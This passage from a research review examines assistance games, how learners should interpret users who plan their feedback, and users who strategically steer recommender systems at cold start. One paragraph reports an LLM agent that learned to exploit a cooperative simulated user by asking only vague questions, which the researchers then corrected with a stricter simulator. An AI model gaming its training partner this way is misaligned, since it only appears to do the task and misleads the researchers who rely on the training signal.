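*NestRL* (2026) replaces these calculations with training. At each level, a program practises with a fixed set of partners from the level below without being told which one it has. It learns to compress the interaction history into a short numerical summary, which it uses in place of explicit beliefs about the partner. The program doesn't have to solve the lower levels again each time it acts, but every level needs training in advance.

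### Solving for an equilibrium

Another way to end the regress is to look directly for an equilibrium. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016, sets up the problem as a game between a person and a robot. Later papers usually call it an assistance game. Both players receive the same reward, which depends on a goal θ that only the person knows. They look for a human strategy $\pi^H$ and a robot strategy $\pi^R$ that maximise

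$$J(\pi^H, \pi^R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t^H, a_t^R; \theta)\right]$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the world, $a_t^H$ and $a_t^R$ are the two players' actions, and γ is the discount factor.

The best pair of strategies is always an equilibrium, because if either player could do better by changing their own strategy, the result would be a better pair. Teaching and interpretation don't have to be written into the game. The person benefits from what the robot does later, so they have a reason to choose informative actions, and the robot has a reason to interpret those actions as informative.

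Finding the best pair of strategies is hard. A human strategy assigns an action to every goal, and a robot strategy assigns a response to every human action. With ten goals and five actions for each player, a single round already has 5¹⁵, or about 31 billion, possible pairs. Longer games can be reduced to a POMDP whose state includes the robot's belief about the goal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac note that later work made this exponentially faster by using the structure of teaching and interpretation, but that it is still too slow to run during an interaction.

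The solution is also hard for the person to carry out, because they generally have to keep track of the robot's current belief. A program can compute equilibrium strategies for both the robot and the person, but it controls only what the robot does.

### Agreeing on which equilibrium to play

Even a person who could do all this might play a different equilibrium from the robot. Suppose a user has two unlabelled buttons, one to ask for more of the same and the other for something new. Either assignment of meanings works perfectly if both sides use it. If they use opposite ones, the learner gets every message wrong, whereas it would be right half the time if it ignored the buttons and guessed. Yang and colleagues use the same three cases to illustrate their measure of communication, with scores of 1, 0 and 1/2.

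There is also an equilibrium in which the user's button presses carry no information. If the learner ignores the buttons, the user has no reason to press them carefully, and if the user presses them at random, the learner is right to ignore them.

People often solve such problems by choosing the option that stands out, which game theorists call a focal point. For example, two friends who forgot to set a time might both turn up at noon. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac suggest that sincere behaviour can be a focal point. Their robot starts from what a person would do working alone, so it interprets a block at the side as a request for the wide shape. This is a good argument for building the ladder from a sincere user even when the aim is an equilibrium. The argument is weaker when people disagree about which action is sincere, as they might about whether finishing a bad film counts as liking it.

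*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies how a person and an assistant could find a good pair of strategies by playing repeatedly. The person's preference can change from round to round, and the assistant sees only the person's action and the reward that follows. The paper separates the difficulty of calculating a good pair from the difficulty of coordinating on it.

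The calculation is hard even for a single planner who controls both players. If a widely believed conjecture in computer science is true, no efficient method can guarantee more than a fraction 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of the long-run reward the best fixed pair would earn. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give algorithms that reach this fraction. The person's algorithm uses their past preferences to work out a good joint plan, plays their half of it and rarely changes it. The assistant's algorithm keeps adapting to what the person does.

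The two sides get there faster if they agree beforehand on a code that lets the person announce a new plan through a sequence of actions. With such a code, the total shortfall over $T$ rounds grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, compared with roughly $T^{3/4}$ without a prior agreement. Halving the average shortfall per round therefore takes about 4 times as many rounds with a code and 16 times as many without one.

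The division of labour seems sensible for real systems, since users are easier to learn from if they don't keep changing what their feedback means. The guarantees are harder to transfer, because they require a person to run an optimisation algorithm in their head and the assistant to observe the true reward after every round. A recommender has to infer from a click or a finished video whether the user was glad of it.

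### What current solvers assume about people

Until recently, researchers had only solved assistance games with around ten or fewer possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) solved one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰. In that game, an assistant has to help a person build a house in a version of Minecraft without seeing the person's plan.

Fixing a model of the person and training the assistant to respond to it as well as possible turns the game into a POMDP for the assistant alone. In this setup, a standard reinforcement learning method barely helped a simulated person build a house, completing at most 7% of it. AssistanceZero uses a neural network to predict the goal and the person's next action, and searches ahead using these predictions. It built 27% of the house and reduced the simulated person's building actions from about 200 to 158.

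Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of the person. Models that only maximised reward built almost the whole house within ten minutes and predicted real people's actions badly. Models that imitated recorded players predicted actions well but built too slowly. The researchers chose a model that combined imitation with planning, which finished 75% of the house in ten minutes, compared with 80% for real people.

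None of these models plans its actions to teach the assistant. The imitation models could have learned some teaching behaviour from their data, since half of the 18 recorded sessions included an expert human helper. But a model that had seen only solo play predicted people's actions in assisted play almost as well as one trained on assisted play, so the data probably contained little teaching. AssistanceZero therefore shows that a learner near the bottom of the ladder can handle an enormous number of goals, but it does not show that anyone can solve the full two-sided game at that scale.

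That was enough to help real players, who needed significantly fewer building actions with the assistant than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for the human expert. They were impressed that it learned from corrections. When someone broke one wrongly placed block, the assistant often removed others like it.

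Work from 2026 on language-model assistants makes similar choices. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) treats a conversation as an assistance game and finds the best questions to ask a fixed model of the user. To make the test more realistic, the assistant's internal model differs from the simulated user it then talks to. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), the simulated user is told to answer only what the assistant asked, give one detail at a time and deflect open-ended questions. In a check of 667 answers for each of two trained assistants, the simulated user rarely volunteered anything, though 20% to 31% of its answers contained two or more hidden details.

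Researchers have a practical reason to keep simulated users from helping too much. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), a cooperative simulated user answered vague questions by revealing the next part of its hidden goal. The agent soon learned to ask only vague questions, such as whether the user had anything to add. The researchers switched to a stricter simulated user for training and kept the cooperative one for testing. This made the agent ask better questions, but it no longer trained with a user who would volunteer information to guide it, as a real person might.

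## What it costs to misjudge whether a user is planning

Designers rarely know whether a person is planning their feedback, so a learner will sometimes guess wrong. It can take a planned answer literally or assume a plan behind a sincere one. Milli and Dragan proved that the second mistake is worse when the person and the learner share an aim.

### The ranking and its proof

Let $H_0$ and $R_0$ be the sincere person and the literal robot at level 0 of the ladder, and let $H_1$ and $R_1$ be the planning person and the planning-aware robot at level 1. $U(R, H)$ is the payoff that the two sides share, such as the reward they earn or the accuracy of the robot's inference. Then

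$$U(R_1, H_1) \ge U(R_0, H_1) \ge U(R_0, H_0) \ge U(R_1, H_0)$$

The proof takes one line for each inequality:

1. $R_1$ is the best response to $H_1$, so $R_0$ can't do better with that person.
2. $H_1$ improves on $H_0$ when the robot is $R_0$, or at least does no worse.
3. $R_0$ is the best response to $H_0$, so $R_1$ can't do better with that person.

The result holds for any game with a common payoff and any two neighbouring nesting levels. Like the argument for climbing the ladder, it assumes that the robot plays a best response, but not that the person does.

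The earlier two-item example shows why assuming that a sincere user is planning is the worse error. A sincere user's answer points to the better item 60% of the time, and a planning user's does so 88% of the time. A learner therefore has 60% confidence in the answer if it assumes the user is sincere, and 88% if it assumes the user is planning. We can score each learner by its squared error, which is the square of the difference between 1 and the probability it gives to the truth. Lower is better, and a learner that ignored the answer would score 0.25.

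| | Literal learner | Planning-aware learner |
|---|---|---|
| Planning user | 0.184 | 0.105 |
| Sincere user | 0.240 | 0.319 |

With a sincere user, the planning-aware learner does worse than if it had ignored the answer. Sincere answers point to the wrong item 40% of the time, and the learner then assigns that item a probability of 88%. The literal learner, which assumes the user is sincere, is too cautious with a planning user. It still does better than with a sincere user, because a planning user's answers are right more often.

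### What the ranking leaves open

The two mismatched pairs differ in both the user and the robot. The literal learner does well when mismatched partly because its user is helping. A designer can't choose the user, so they need to know how much each assumption hurts performance with each kind of user.

In the table, wrongly assuming that a user is planning adds 0.079 to the error, and so does wrongly assuming that a user is sincere. The planning-aware learner is therefore better on average whenever more than half of the users plan. This threshold would be higher under a score that penalises confident mistakes more heavily. For example, it is about 57% when learners are scored by the logarithm of the probability they give to the truth.

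The ranking shows that the literal robot has the better worst case. It never does worse than $U(R_0, H_0)$ with either person, while the planning-aware robot can. This is a good reason to choose the literal robot when a designer knows little about the users or when confident mistakes would do serious harm.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a planning-aware robot gives people more control, even if its model of them is wrong. In their block-building example, a literal robot that starts 80% sure the person wants the tall shape builds it whatever the person does. With a planning-aware robot, the block the person places determines which shape gets built.

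Suppose 80% of people want the tall shape. The literal robot then satisfies only those people. If people are sincere, the planning-aware robot satisfies only 60%, because half of those who want the tall shape start with a block at the side and get the wide one. But they can learn to put the block on top, and then everyone gets the right shape. The 20% whom the literal robot fails can't get the shape they want by acting differently. The planning-aware robot therefore looks better when people use it often enough to learn how it responds, and worse when they use it once.

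### A test with people who were trying to teach

Milli and Dragan tested the ranking on data from *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026; first appeared in 2016). Sixty people moved across a grid of tiles to a goal worth 10 points, and the researchers excluded two for missing data. Each of three tile colours (orange, purple and cyan) could be safe or carry a 2-point penalty, which gives eight possible reward functions. Participants knew which colours were safe.

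Both groups earned points, but one group also read that another person would watch each participant's path and then use what they learned from it on a different grid. That person's points would count towards the participant's bonus.

The people teaching took paths through several safe colours and often went back and forth between them. They revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 in the other group, but earned about as many points. Ho and colleagues also gave the paths to a standard inverse reinforcement learning program, which assumes sincere behaviour. The program recovered the rewards better from the teaching paths, as expected from the middle inequality in the ranking.

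Milli and Dragan's two robots started with equal odds on the eight reward functions and chose the most likely one after seeing a person's path. The literal robot modeled people as taking good routes with occasional mistakes. The planning-aware robot modeled them as balancing their own points against raising the probability the literal robot gave to the true reward function.

As the theory predicts, the planning-aware robot did significantly worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. But the first inequality didn't hold. Even with people who were trying to teach, the planning-aware robot was slightly less accurate than the literal one, though not significantly. Modelling the teaching therefore brought no detectable benefit, but the data don't show that it did harm. This is still surprising, because the robot used a leading cognitive model of teaching,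 with settings that earlier work had matched to human demonstrations. When simulated people followed that model exactly, the planning-aware robot did better than the literal one.

Milli and Dragan suggest that people vary in how much they teach. The sincere model fit better for 89.7% of the people who weren't teaching, but the teaching model fit better for only 70.0% of those who were. When they simulated a group in which 70% followed the teaching model and the rest were sincere, the planning-aware robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

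They also considered people who switch between the two kinds of behaviour from step to step. For the whole teaching group, the best estimate was that people chose half of their actions to teach. The planning-aware robot was 97% accurate with simulated people who all did this. Estimates for individuals varied widely and tended somewhat to cluster around two values. When they simulated that variation, accuracy fell to 90% again.

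This explains only part of the result, because a planning-aware robot with 90% accuracy would still have beaten the literal one. Real people must also depart from the model in other ways. Milli and Dragan think these "unknown unknowns" are the stronger reason to prefer a literal robot. That seems right for this task, but one dataset and one model of teaching are limited evidence about planning-aware learners in general.

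### Better predictions can give worse inferences

Giving the planning-aware robot a more accurate model of people did not improve its inferences. This model was a mixture of the sincere and teaching models, and it predicted the teaching group's actions far better than either model alone, even when one of them had a weight of only 1%. This is probably because each model assigns almost no probability to some of the things people do, and a small share of the other model is enough to prevent that.

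The reason is that predicting what people do and inferring what they want are different tasks. Suppose an app shows a horror film to equal numbers of horror fans and other people, and has two models of how they respond:

| | Press "like" | Skip slowly | Skip fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fans, actual behaviour | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| Others, actual behaviour | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Fans, model 1 | 20% | 20% | 60% |
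| Others, model 1 | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Fans, model 2 | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Others, model 2 | 20% | 60% | 20% |

Model 1 predicts behaviour better. It gives what people do an average probability of 39% (geometric mean), compared with 28% for model 2. But model 1 predicts the same behaviour for fans and others, so it can't be used to tell them apart. After a "like", model 2 gives a probability of 60/(60 + 20) = 75% that the person is a fan, which is correct because 30 of every 40 likes come from fans.

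Bayes' rule uses only the ratio of a response's probabilities under the different hypotheses. Model 2 badly underestimates the probability of fast skips, but the error cancels because it is off by the same factor for both groups. Milli and Dragan prove the general point with a similar example. They suggest fitting models directly for accuracy in inferring aims, but note that this is harder to compute because each step has to compare all the possible aims.

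It also requires examples in which the designer already knows what people want. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes studies that used tasks with known rewards to estimate how reliable people are or what they believe about their surroundings. Such examples are easy to create in a gridworld, where the experimenter sets the rewards, but much harder to get for someone's taste in films.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outcomes, and a program infers a reward function from their choices. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues taught ten people to compare two stretches of a delivery game by the points earned in each. A model that assumes people compare them this way predicted 75.5% of their choices, compared with 53.7% for an untrained group. Yet the reward functions learned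 with that model produced near-optimal play less often.

The problem seems to have been the choice of comparisons. Few showed one route finishing before the other, and without such pairs this model can't determine whether every step's reward should be higher or lower by the same amount. Adding 50 artificial comparisons in which one route finished first improved the results. So even when people behave just as a model assumes, their answers may not reveal what they want if they are asked the wrong questions.

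### Why a mixture helped in the word search

The gridworld results seem to conflict with those of Peltola and colleagues on whether modelling real people's plans helps. Peltola and colleagues' mixture of sincere and planning users protected the learner in simulations and outperformed a literal learner in a test with ten people. In both studies, however, treating a sincere user as a planner harmed the learner's performance.

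The kind of feedback probably explains much of the difference. With a yes-or-no question, a model can be wrong only about how likely each answer is. People can teach in many ways by moving along a path across a grid, and a model built around one of those ways may misinterpret another. In a separate experiment by Ho and colleagues, people showing someone where a goal was often swerved on their way to one corner, although the model predicted that they would move as they ordinarily did there. They may have been trying to show that they were heading straight for the corner.

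The participants' incentives also differed. People doing the word search only had to help the system, while those in the gridworld were also earning points for themselves and could reasonably differ in how they balanced the two goals.

Peltola and colleagues' learner began with an uncertain estimate of how much a user planned and updated it with every answer, whereas the robot in Milli and Dragan's test of the mixture used the same weight for everyone. Even a fixed mixture can reduce the error from misjudging the user. In the two-item example, a learner that gives the two models equal weight reaches 74% confidence after a "yes". This adds only 0.02 to its squared error with either user, a quarter of what picking the wrong model adds.

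Running both methods on the same task would help separate these explanations. Following people over time would also be useful, since someone may start out sincere and begin to plan once they understand the system. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* points out that earlier work on learning from imperfect people assumed that the way they behave stays fixed.

### Recognising the type and acting on it

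A learner that correctly identifies the type of user must still change what it does. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with language models that built block structures from written instructions. One speaker, Pia, left out a colour or number only when the builder could infer it from the previous structure. The other, Lisa, also left out details when that inference would be wrong. A builder that treats Lisa like Pia makes the same kind of mistake as a learner that treats a sincere user as a teacher.

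The builder gained 10 points for a correct structure, lost 10 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking a question. A builder who asked and then followed the instructions correctly therefore netted 5 points, so asking was worthwhile whenever the builder was less than 75% sure of the correct structure. Pia's incomplete instructions always matched the natural inference, so asking her wasted 5 points. Lisa's matched it in only 4 of 12 cases, so guessing lost 3.3 points on average.

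The three models tested, all from 2025, gave lower confidence ratings for Lisa's incomplete instructions than for Pia's. But when they could ask questions, they either asked both speakers too many or guessed when they should have asked. Newer models may do better, but a system that passes a test of recognising sincere users won't necessarily treat them appropriately.

### Which errors do the most damage

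A model of a user can be wrong about more than planning. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that a small bias in behaviour can cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward if an adversary chooses the bias. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, however, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model, so gradual improvements to the model are worth making.

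Misjudging how far ahead a user plans can be a serious error. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person who looks at most four steps ahead and walks to a nearby reward because a better one is beyond that range. A learner that assumes long-range planning concludes that the distant reward can't be much better. In the paper's simulations, such mistakes about how people choose did far more damage than the irrational choices themselves. A learner with the right model could often interpret those choices well.

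The learner can also be wrong about which options the person had. In an example from *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), a shopper who can't properly evaluate a cheaper product buys the one in flashy packaging, and a robot concludes that they like flashy packaging. At worst, such an error can lead a learner to the opposite of what the person wants. Recommenders can make the same mistake. The survey by Liu and colleagues showed that many YouTube users don't know about the "Not interested" button, so a system shouldn't treat their failure to press it as a choice.

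*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* also finds that some wrong assumptions are much less harmful than others, and suggests that designers choose the safer assumption when unsure. Milli and Dragan apply the same idea to planning when they argue for the literal robot.

### Making the learner easier to teach

Milli and Dragan propose helping people teach instead of building robots that interpret people's feedback as teaching. A simple robot may do better than a sophisticated one if people can predict how it will respond. The ranking supports this, since with a literal robot, a person who teaches never does worse than a person who is sincere, and the robot needs no model of teaching. Peltola and colleagues also consider predictability an important design goal, because it helps users choose their answers and makes those answers easier to model, since the user's picture of the system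 is more likely to be correct.

But a simple learner isn't always easy to teach. The literal robot in the block-building example is perfectly predictable, yet someone who wants the wide shape has no way to get it. For each thing a person might want, there has to be some feedback that would lead the learner to it.

The learner can also help by showing what it believes. If a robot says that red cards belong in the first pile, its teacher may assume the robot is certain. *Second-order Theory of Mind for Human Teachers and Robot Learners* (2025) therefore has the robot also express how confident it is. *Can you see how I learn?* (2025) studied what people infer from watching robots learn, and recommends interfaces that make clear whether a robot is acting on its past experience or on the outcome it expects.

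A more direct approach is to ask people for the kind of feedback the learner assumes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried this by training people, and also by changing only the wording of a question. With nine people in each group, replacing "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" raised the share of choices that the points-based model predicted from 54.8% to 65.2%. The learned reward functions also led to near-optimal play more often.

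Training had larger effects, but they didn't always carry over to a new game. People who had learned to compare paths by points earned still did so, and the model predicted 86.3% of their choices, compared with 60.0% without training. People who had learned to judge how far each path fell short of the best possible play were no more consistent with that rule than an untrained group (72.6% against 72.9%). The researchers suspect the calculation was too tiring, and those participants reported more trouble focusing. There was also less room for training to help, because the untrained group already followed that rule fairly closely by intuition.

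## Steering a recommender that shares the user's aims

A new user of a recommender has no record, so the system shows them a mixture of items and estimates their tastes from the few they choose. Engineers call this period the cold start. Haupt and colleagues model users who know that these first choices will determine what they see afterwards. The system in their model has the same objective as each user, yet users may still hide some of their tastes from it.

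The planning users in the word search helped a learner that was learning about only one person. A recommender serves many people, so what it infers from one person's record depends on how everyone else behaves.

### The cold-start model

The interaction has three steps:

1. The system commits to a policy g, a rule that turns a user's cold-start record into one type of content to serve afterwards. Users know the rule.
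2. During the cold start, the system shows items of several types, and type j makes up a share $p^j$ of them. The user chooses a plan, which is a probability $a^j$ of consuming an item of each type.
3. The system counts how many items of each type the user consumed, and from then on serves the type that the policy prescribes.

A user's taste $\theta^j$ is the probability that they like an item of type j. Consuming a liked item is worth 1, consuming a disliked item is worth −1, and skipping is worth 0. The cold start is therefore worth

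$$\sum_j p^j\left(2\min\{\theta^j, a^j\} - a^j\right)$$

A sincere user consumes exactly the items they like ($a^j = \theta^j$), which maximises this sum. Any other choice means missing items they like or consuming items they dislike.

If the system then serves type x, the later phase is worth $W\theta^x$. Here $W = \delta/(1-\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the discount factor per round, so more patient users have a higher $W$.

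The system observes only how many items of each type a user consumes. The count for type j follows a Poisson distribution (the usual model for the number of rare, independent events) with mean $p^j a^j$, so the chance that a user consumes nothing of that type is $e^{-p^j a^j}$. Users with different tastes can therefore produce the same counts, and even a user with strong tastes can have a count of zero for every type.

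### Taking consumption at face value or anticipating the steering

In what Haupt and colleagues call a naive platform equilibrium, the system treats each group's consumption plan as a sincere expression of its tastes and chooses the best policy for those tastes. The users act strategically and choose the best plan for themselves given that policy. The result is stable because the observed consumption always matches what the system predicts. If a group never watches a certain kind of video, the system infers that the group dislikes it, and nothing in the data contradicts this.

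In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the system has access to the true distribution of users' tastes. It commits to the policy that gives users the highest total payoff once they have responded to it. Haupt and colleagues prove that this payoff is at least as high as in the naive equilibrium, because the system could always copy the naive policy and get the same response from users.

Users' true tastes are hard to learn when most of the available data comes from people who are steering. Haupt and colleagues suggest using explicit signals such as likes and follows, which users can give without giving up anything they want to watch. But people in the music-player experiment also adjusted their likes, so explicit signals need interpretation too.

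### Why patient users distort

Suppose everyone is sincere and the system serves different content to people with different records. It has to treat everyone with the same record alike, so a user who knows their own tastes can gain by making their record look less like those of users with different tastes. This is true even though the system shares their aims and would serve them correctly if it had that information.

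Haupt and colleagues' first theorem turns this into a condition on patience. Some user can improve their later recommendations by never consuming a certain type j. Call the improvement C per unit of later weight. The sacrifice is at most $\theta^j$ and happens once, while the benefit is $CW$, which grows without limit as δ approaches 1. Distorting pays whenever

$$\delta > \frac{\theta^j}{C + \theta^j}$$

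With $\theta^j = 0.9$ and C = 0.05, this means a discount factor above about 0.947, or a later phase that is weighted at least 18 times as much as one round.

The theorem assumes that the system serves at least two types of content, that nobody is indifferent between them, and that all tastes lie strictly between 0 and 1. It shows that if users are patient enough, they will not all give sincere feedback. It does not show that every group distorts its feedback, or that real users are that patient.

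### A majority and a minority

Haupt and colleagues illustrate the problem with two groups who both like mainstream content but otherwise differ in taste. The numbers below are recalculated because the example in the 2023 preprint doesn't work as printed. Its formula makes the "minority" more than half of the population (57% with the tastes used here), and the formula for the minority's payoff doesn't match the policy described. No corrected version seems to exist, and Haupt (2025), in *Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion*, still cites the 2023 version.

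Suppose the minority is 45% of users, each type makes up a third of the cold start, and the later phase has weight W = 1.85.

| | Majority content | Mainstream content | Minority content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority's tastes | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Minority's tastes | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The system serves minority content to anyone who consumed any minority content, and to anyone who consumed nothing. Everyone else gets majority content.

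A minority member who avoids mainstream content is certain to get minority content later. Their total is

$$\frac{0.9}{3} + 1.85 \times 0.9 = 1.965$$

A sincere member enjoys twice as much in the cold start (0.6 instead of 0.3). But they may happen to consume a mainstream item and no minority item, in which case the system takes them for a majority user. The probability of this is $(1 - e^{-0.3})\,e^{-0.3} = 0.192$, so their total is

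$$0.6 + 1.85 \times 0.9 \times (1 - 0.192) \approx 1.945$$

The minority therefore avoids mainstream content that it likes. It has no reason to also watch minority items it dislikes, as the preprint claims, because avoiding mainstream content already guarantees the right recommendation. Majority members do best by being sincere, which gets them 1.501.

The system's policy also makes sense given its estimates. Because minority members never watch mainstream content, the system infers that they don't like it. A user with an empty record is a minority member with probability 0.53, so the system estimates that minority content is worth 0.48 to that user on average, majority content 0.47 and mainstream content only 0.42. Mainstream content would actually be worth 0.9 to everyone.

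This mistake is expensive for the majority. About 53% of its members consume nothing in the cold start and then get content they never like. Better outcomes are possible with the same tastes:

| | Minority member | Majority member | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority avoids mainstream content | 1.965 | 1.501 | 1.710 |
| Everyone gets mainstream content | 2.265 | 2.298 | 2.283 |
| Everyone is sincere | 2.265 | 2.351 | 2.312 |

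The middle row supports Haupt and colleagues' point, which they make with their own figures, that not personalising at all can be better than personalising from distorted data. The last row is also a naive equilibrium. If everyone is sincere, the system learns that both groups like mainstream content and serves it to anyone who has consumed neither group's own content. Minority members then gain nothing by hiding their mainstream tastes. The problem in the first row therefore comes partly from a self-confirming belief. A system that knew the true tastes could do at least as well as the last row by committing to its policy.

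The example also works only for a narrow range of parameters. The minority has to make up at least 44.3% of users, or the system would serve majority content to people with empty records. W has to lie between about 1.74 and 1.88. Below that range the minority is sincere, and above it (including at the preprint's value of 2) majority members start watching mainstream items they dislike so that their records aren't empty. The example proves that users can distort their feedback when their interests coincide with the system's, but it is little evidence of how often they would.

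### What one member's distortion does to the others

When most of the minority avoids mainstream content, watching it becomes a sign of belonging to the majority. A minority member who keeps watching it therefore gets 1.945, which is 0.32 less than the 2.265 they would get if the whole group were sincere.

Haupt and colleagues' second theorem is that, with two groups, a member who distorts their behaviour would do at least as well if everyone else in their group were sincere. Distortion leads the system to predict more extreme behaviour from the group, so each member has to work harder to be recognised. In the example, the claim holds with equality, since someone who avoids mainstream content gets 1.965 either way.

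But the claim isn't true in general. Suppose both groups like mainstream content only half of the time, the minority share is 48% and W is 1.64. Avoiding mainstream content is again the minority's best plan, and is worth 1.78. If the other minority members were sincere, the system would serve majority content to anyone with an empty record, and the same plan would be worth only 0.68. The proof doesn't account for the fact that when a group avoids mainstream content, an empty record becomes evidence of belonging to that group, which helps its members. The majority is worse off in this example, getting 1.15 instead of 2.14.

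So distortion reliably hurts members of the group whose records look like the other group's, but it can help those who distort. A group may therefore have good reason to keep distorting, which makes the habit harder to break than the theorem implies.

### Giving the minority more weight

Haupt and colleagues propose three remedies for a system that can't find out the true distribution of tastes. One is to treat the minority as larger than it appears in the data, for example by adding copies of its members' records to the training set.

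If a group distorts its feedback in a two-group equilibrium, extra weight provably makes possible a plan that is at least as good for the group in the cold start, and one that is at least as good for it later. These may be different plans, and the proof doesn't show that members would choose either.

The extra weight makes no difference in the main example. The system already gives minority content to people with empty records. It also assigns zero probability to a minority member watching mainstream content, and multiplying zero by a larger weight still gives zero.

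The remedy can make a difference when the minority is smaller. Suppose the minority share is 40% and everyone consumes as in the main example. The system would serve majority content to people with empty records, but if it treats the share as 45%, it serves them minority content instead. Minority members gain 1.23 on average and majority members lose 0.98. Because there are more majority members, the average payoff across all users falls by about 0.1. Haupt and colleagues acknowledge that the remedy can reduce total welfare.

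The case for extra weight is stronger if the concern is fairness. Haupt (2025) shows that if a system measures both groups' tastes with equally noisy signals and maximises total welfare, minority content never exceeds the minority's share of users. Suppose the minority is 20% of users, and the two groups' signals are centred on 0 and 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Minority content makes up only 16% of recommendations, and the system recommends the right content to 62% of the minority and 95% of the majority. Raising minority content to 20% would increase the minority's figure to 71% and lower accuracy across all users by only about half a percentage point.

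This argument weakens if minority members are already steering. Haupt (2025), in *The Economic Engineering of Personalized Experiences*, describes users as making an effort to reduce errors in how a system measures their tastes. That effort can make the errors unequal between groups, and minority content can then exceed the minority's share of users. In the main example, 45% of users belong to the minority but 74% end up with minority content, so a designer who added weight to minority content would be correcting in the wrong direction.

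### Promising to ignore some consumption

A system can also announce that certain content won't affect a user's recommendations, as if the app switched to a private mode for that content. If users believe the promise, they have no reason to distort their consumption of it. Haupt and colleagues prove that when the content doesn't help to tell users apart, some plan and policy then improve the cold start.

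They warn that the system loses evidence, so later recommendations may get worse. This doesn't happen in the main example. If the system ignores mainstream consumption when classifying users, minority members watch what they like, and the outcome is the same as if everyone were sincere. This works only if the system still uses mainstream consumption to learn what each group likes. If it deleted the data, it would have no evidence that mainstream content is a safe choice.

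The warning does apply if the system has to choose between the two groups' own content, for example because it has run out of mainstream items. It would then serve majority content whenever it was in doubt. Minority members would start watching minority items they dislike so that the system would recognise them, and would still get only about 1.04.

Haupt and colleagues also claim, wrongly, that the ability to make such promises never leads to a new equilibrium with lower welfare. They argue that restricting a player's options can't create new equilibria, but a restriction can do so by stopping the player from leaving a bad outcome. If the system in the example promised to ignore majority content, it would serve mainstream content to all majority members. They would get 2.298 each instead of the 2.351 they get when everyone is sincere and the system uses all the data, and the minority would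 gain nothing. Whether a promise helps therefore depends on what the system promises to ignore.

### Changing what new users see

The remaining remedy is to choose different items for the cold start. A system that can change the mixture can always keep the old one, so the option does no harm if the system judges the results correctly.

Haupt and colleagues also show that replacing one type of content with another that every group likes at least as much improves the cold start, provided users consume the new type as they did the old. Replacing it with content on which the groups differ more improves later recommendations, provided users are sincere. Both conditions rule out some of the steering that the remedy is meant to address, since users may change their plans when the items change.

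The two aims also conflict. In the example, everyone enjoys mainstream content, but it doesn't distinguish the groups. If the system dropped it and showed equal amounts of majority and minority content, the chance that a sincere minority member consumed something distinctive would rise from 26% to 36%, and the majority's chance would rise from 28% to 39%. But the cold start would be worth 0.15 less to the minority and 0.13 less to the majority. If the system can fall back on mainstream content later, the better identification is worth only 0.02 to the majority and nothing to the minority, so the change isn't worth making.

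Of the three remedies, ignoring mainstream consumption works best in this example because it removes users' reason to distort their feedback and loses little when a safe fallback exists.

### Do users know the policy?

The model assumes users know exactly how the system will respond to every possible record. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) tested how well people can work out a ranking rule by observing its output. They assigned 1,250 people to 25 algorithms for ranking political posts. Participants saw a ranked feed, practised with feedback, and then predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher.

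They were right 85% of the time when the algorithm followed a single familiar idea and applied it as a person would, such as ranking posts by likes or by a language model's rating of writing quality. They were right only 54% of the time for the other algorithms, barely better than guessing. These included simple rules that few people would think of, such as counting commas, and combinations such as likes minus twenty times retweets, divided by views.

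The policy in the example seems closer to the second kind, since it treats an empty record like one containing minority content. Real recommenders are more complicated, and people have to learn about them without practice questions. A small amount of doubt about the system is enough to change behaviour. A minority member who thinks the system might ignore views of mainstream content benefits from avoiding that content only if they are at least 94% sure that the system counts those views.

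Popowski and colleagues also found that participants whose description of the algorithm fully matched the real one predicted correctly 97.5% of the time. So the hard part is discovering the rule, and announcing it could help. This favours the promise to ignore mainstream content, which is a single simple rule that users can understand if they agree with the system about what counts as mainstream.

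Users can instead move first. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models users who commit to habits of engagement and an algorithm that infers those habits from its data and responds. Users then don't need the system to publish a policy, but they still need to foresee its response. Shirali finds that steering benefits only users who look far enough ahead, and that a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click, can greatly reduce how far ahead they need to look.

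### Does learning stop after the cold start?

Haupt and colleagues acknowledge that real systems keep learning. They separate the two phases only to make the incentives clear, and they expect the same incentives to exist without the separation. The repeated game in Cen and colleagues' 2023 paper supports this expectation, since its platform keeps learning and its users still steer it.

But continued learning can greatly reduce the benefit of distorting one's choices. In the example, a user whom the system misclassifies gets the wrong content forever. If the system corrected its mistakes, avoiding mainstream content would benefit the user only if a mistake lasted at least seven rounds. Gathering more evidence before deciding also reduces the benefit. A sincere minority member in the example consumes only 0.6 items on average before the system decides. If the cold start were ten times as long,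 W would have to be about 70, rather than 1.74, for avoidance to be worthwhile.

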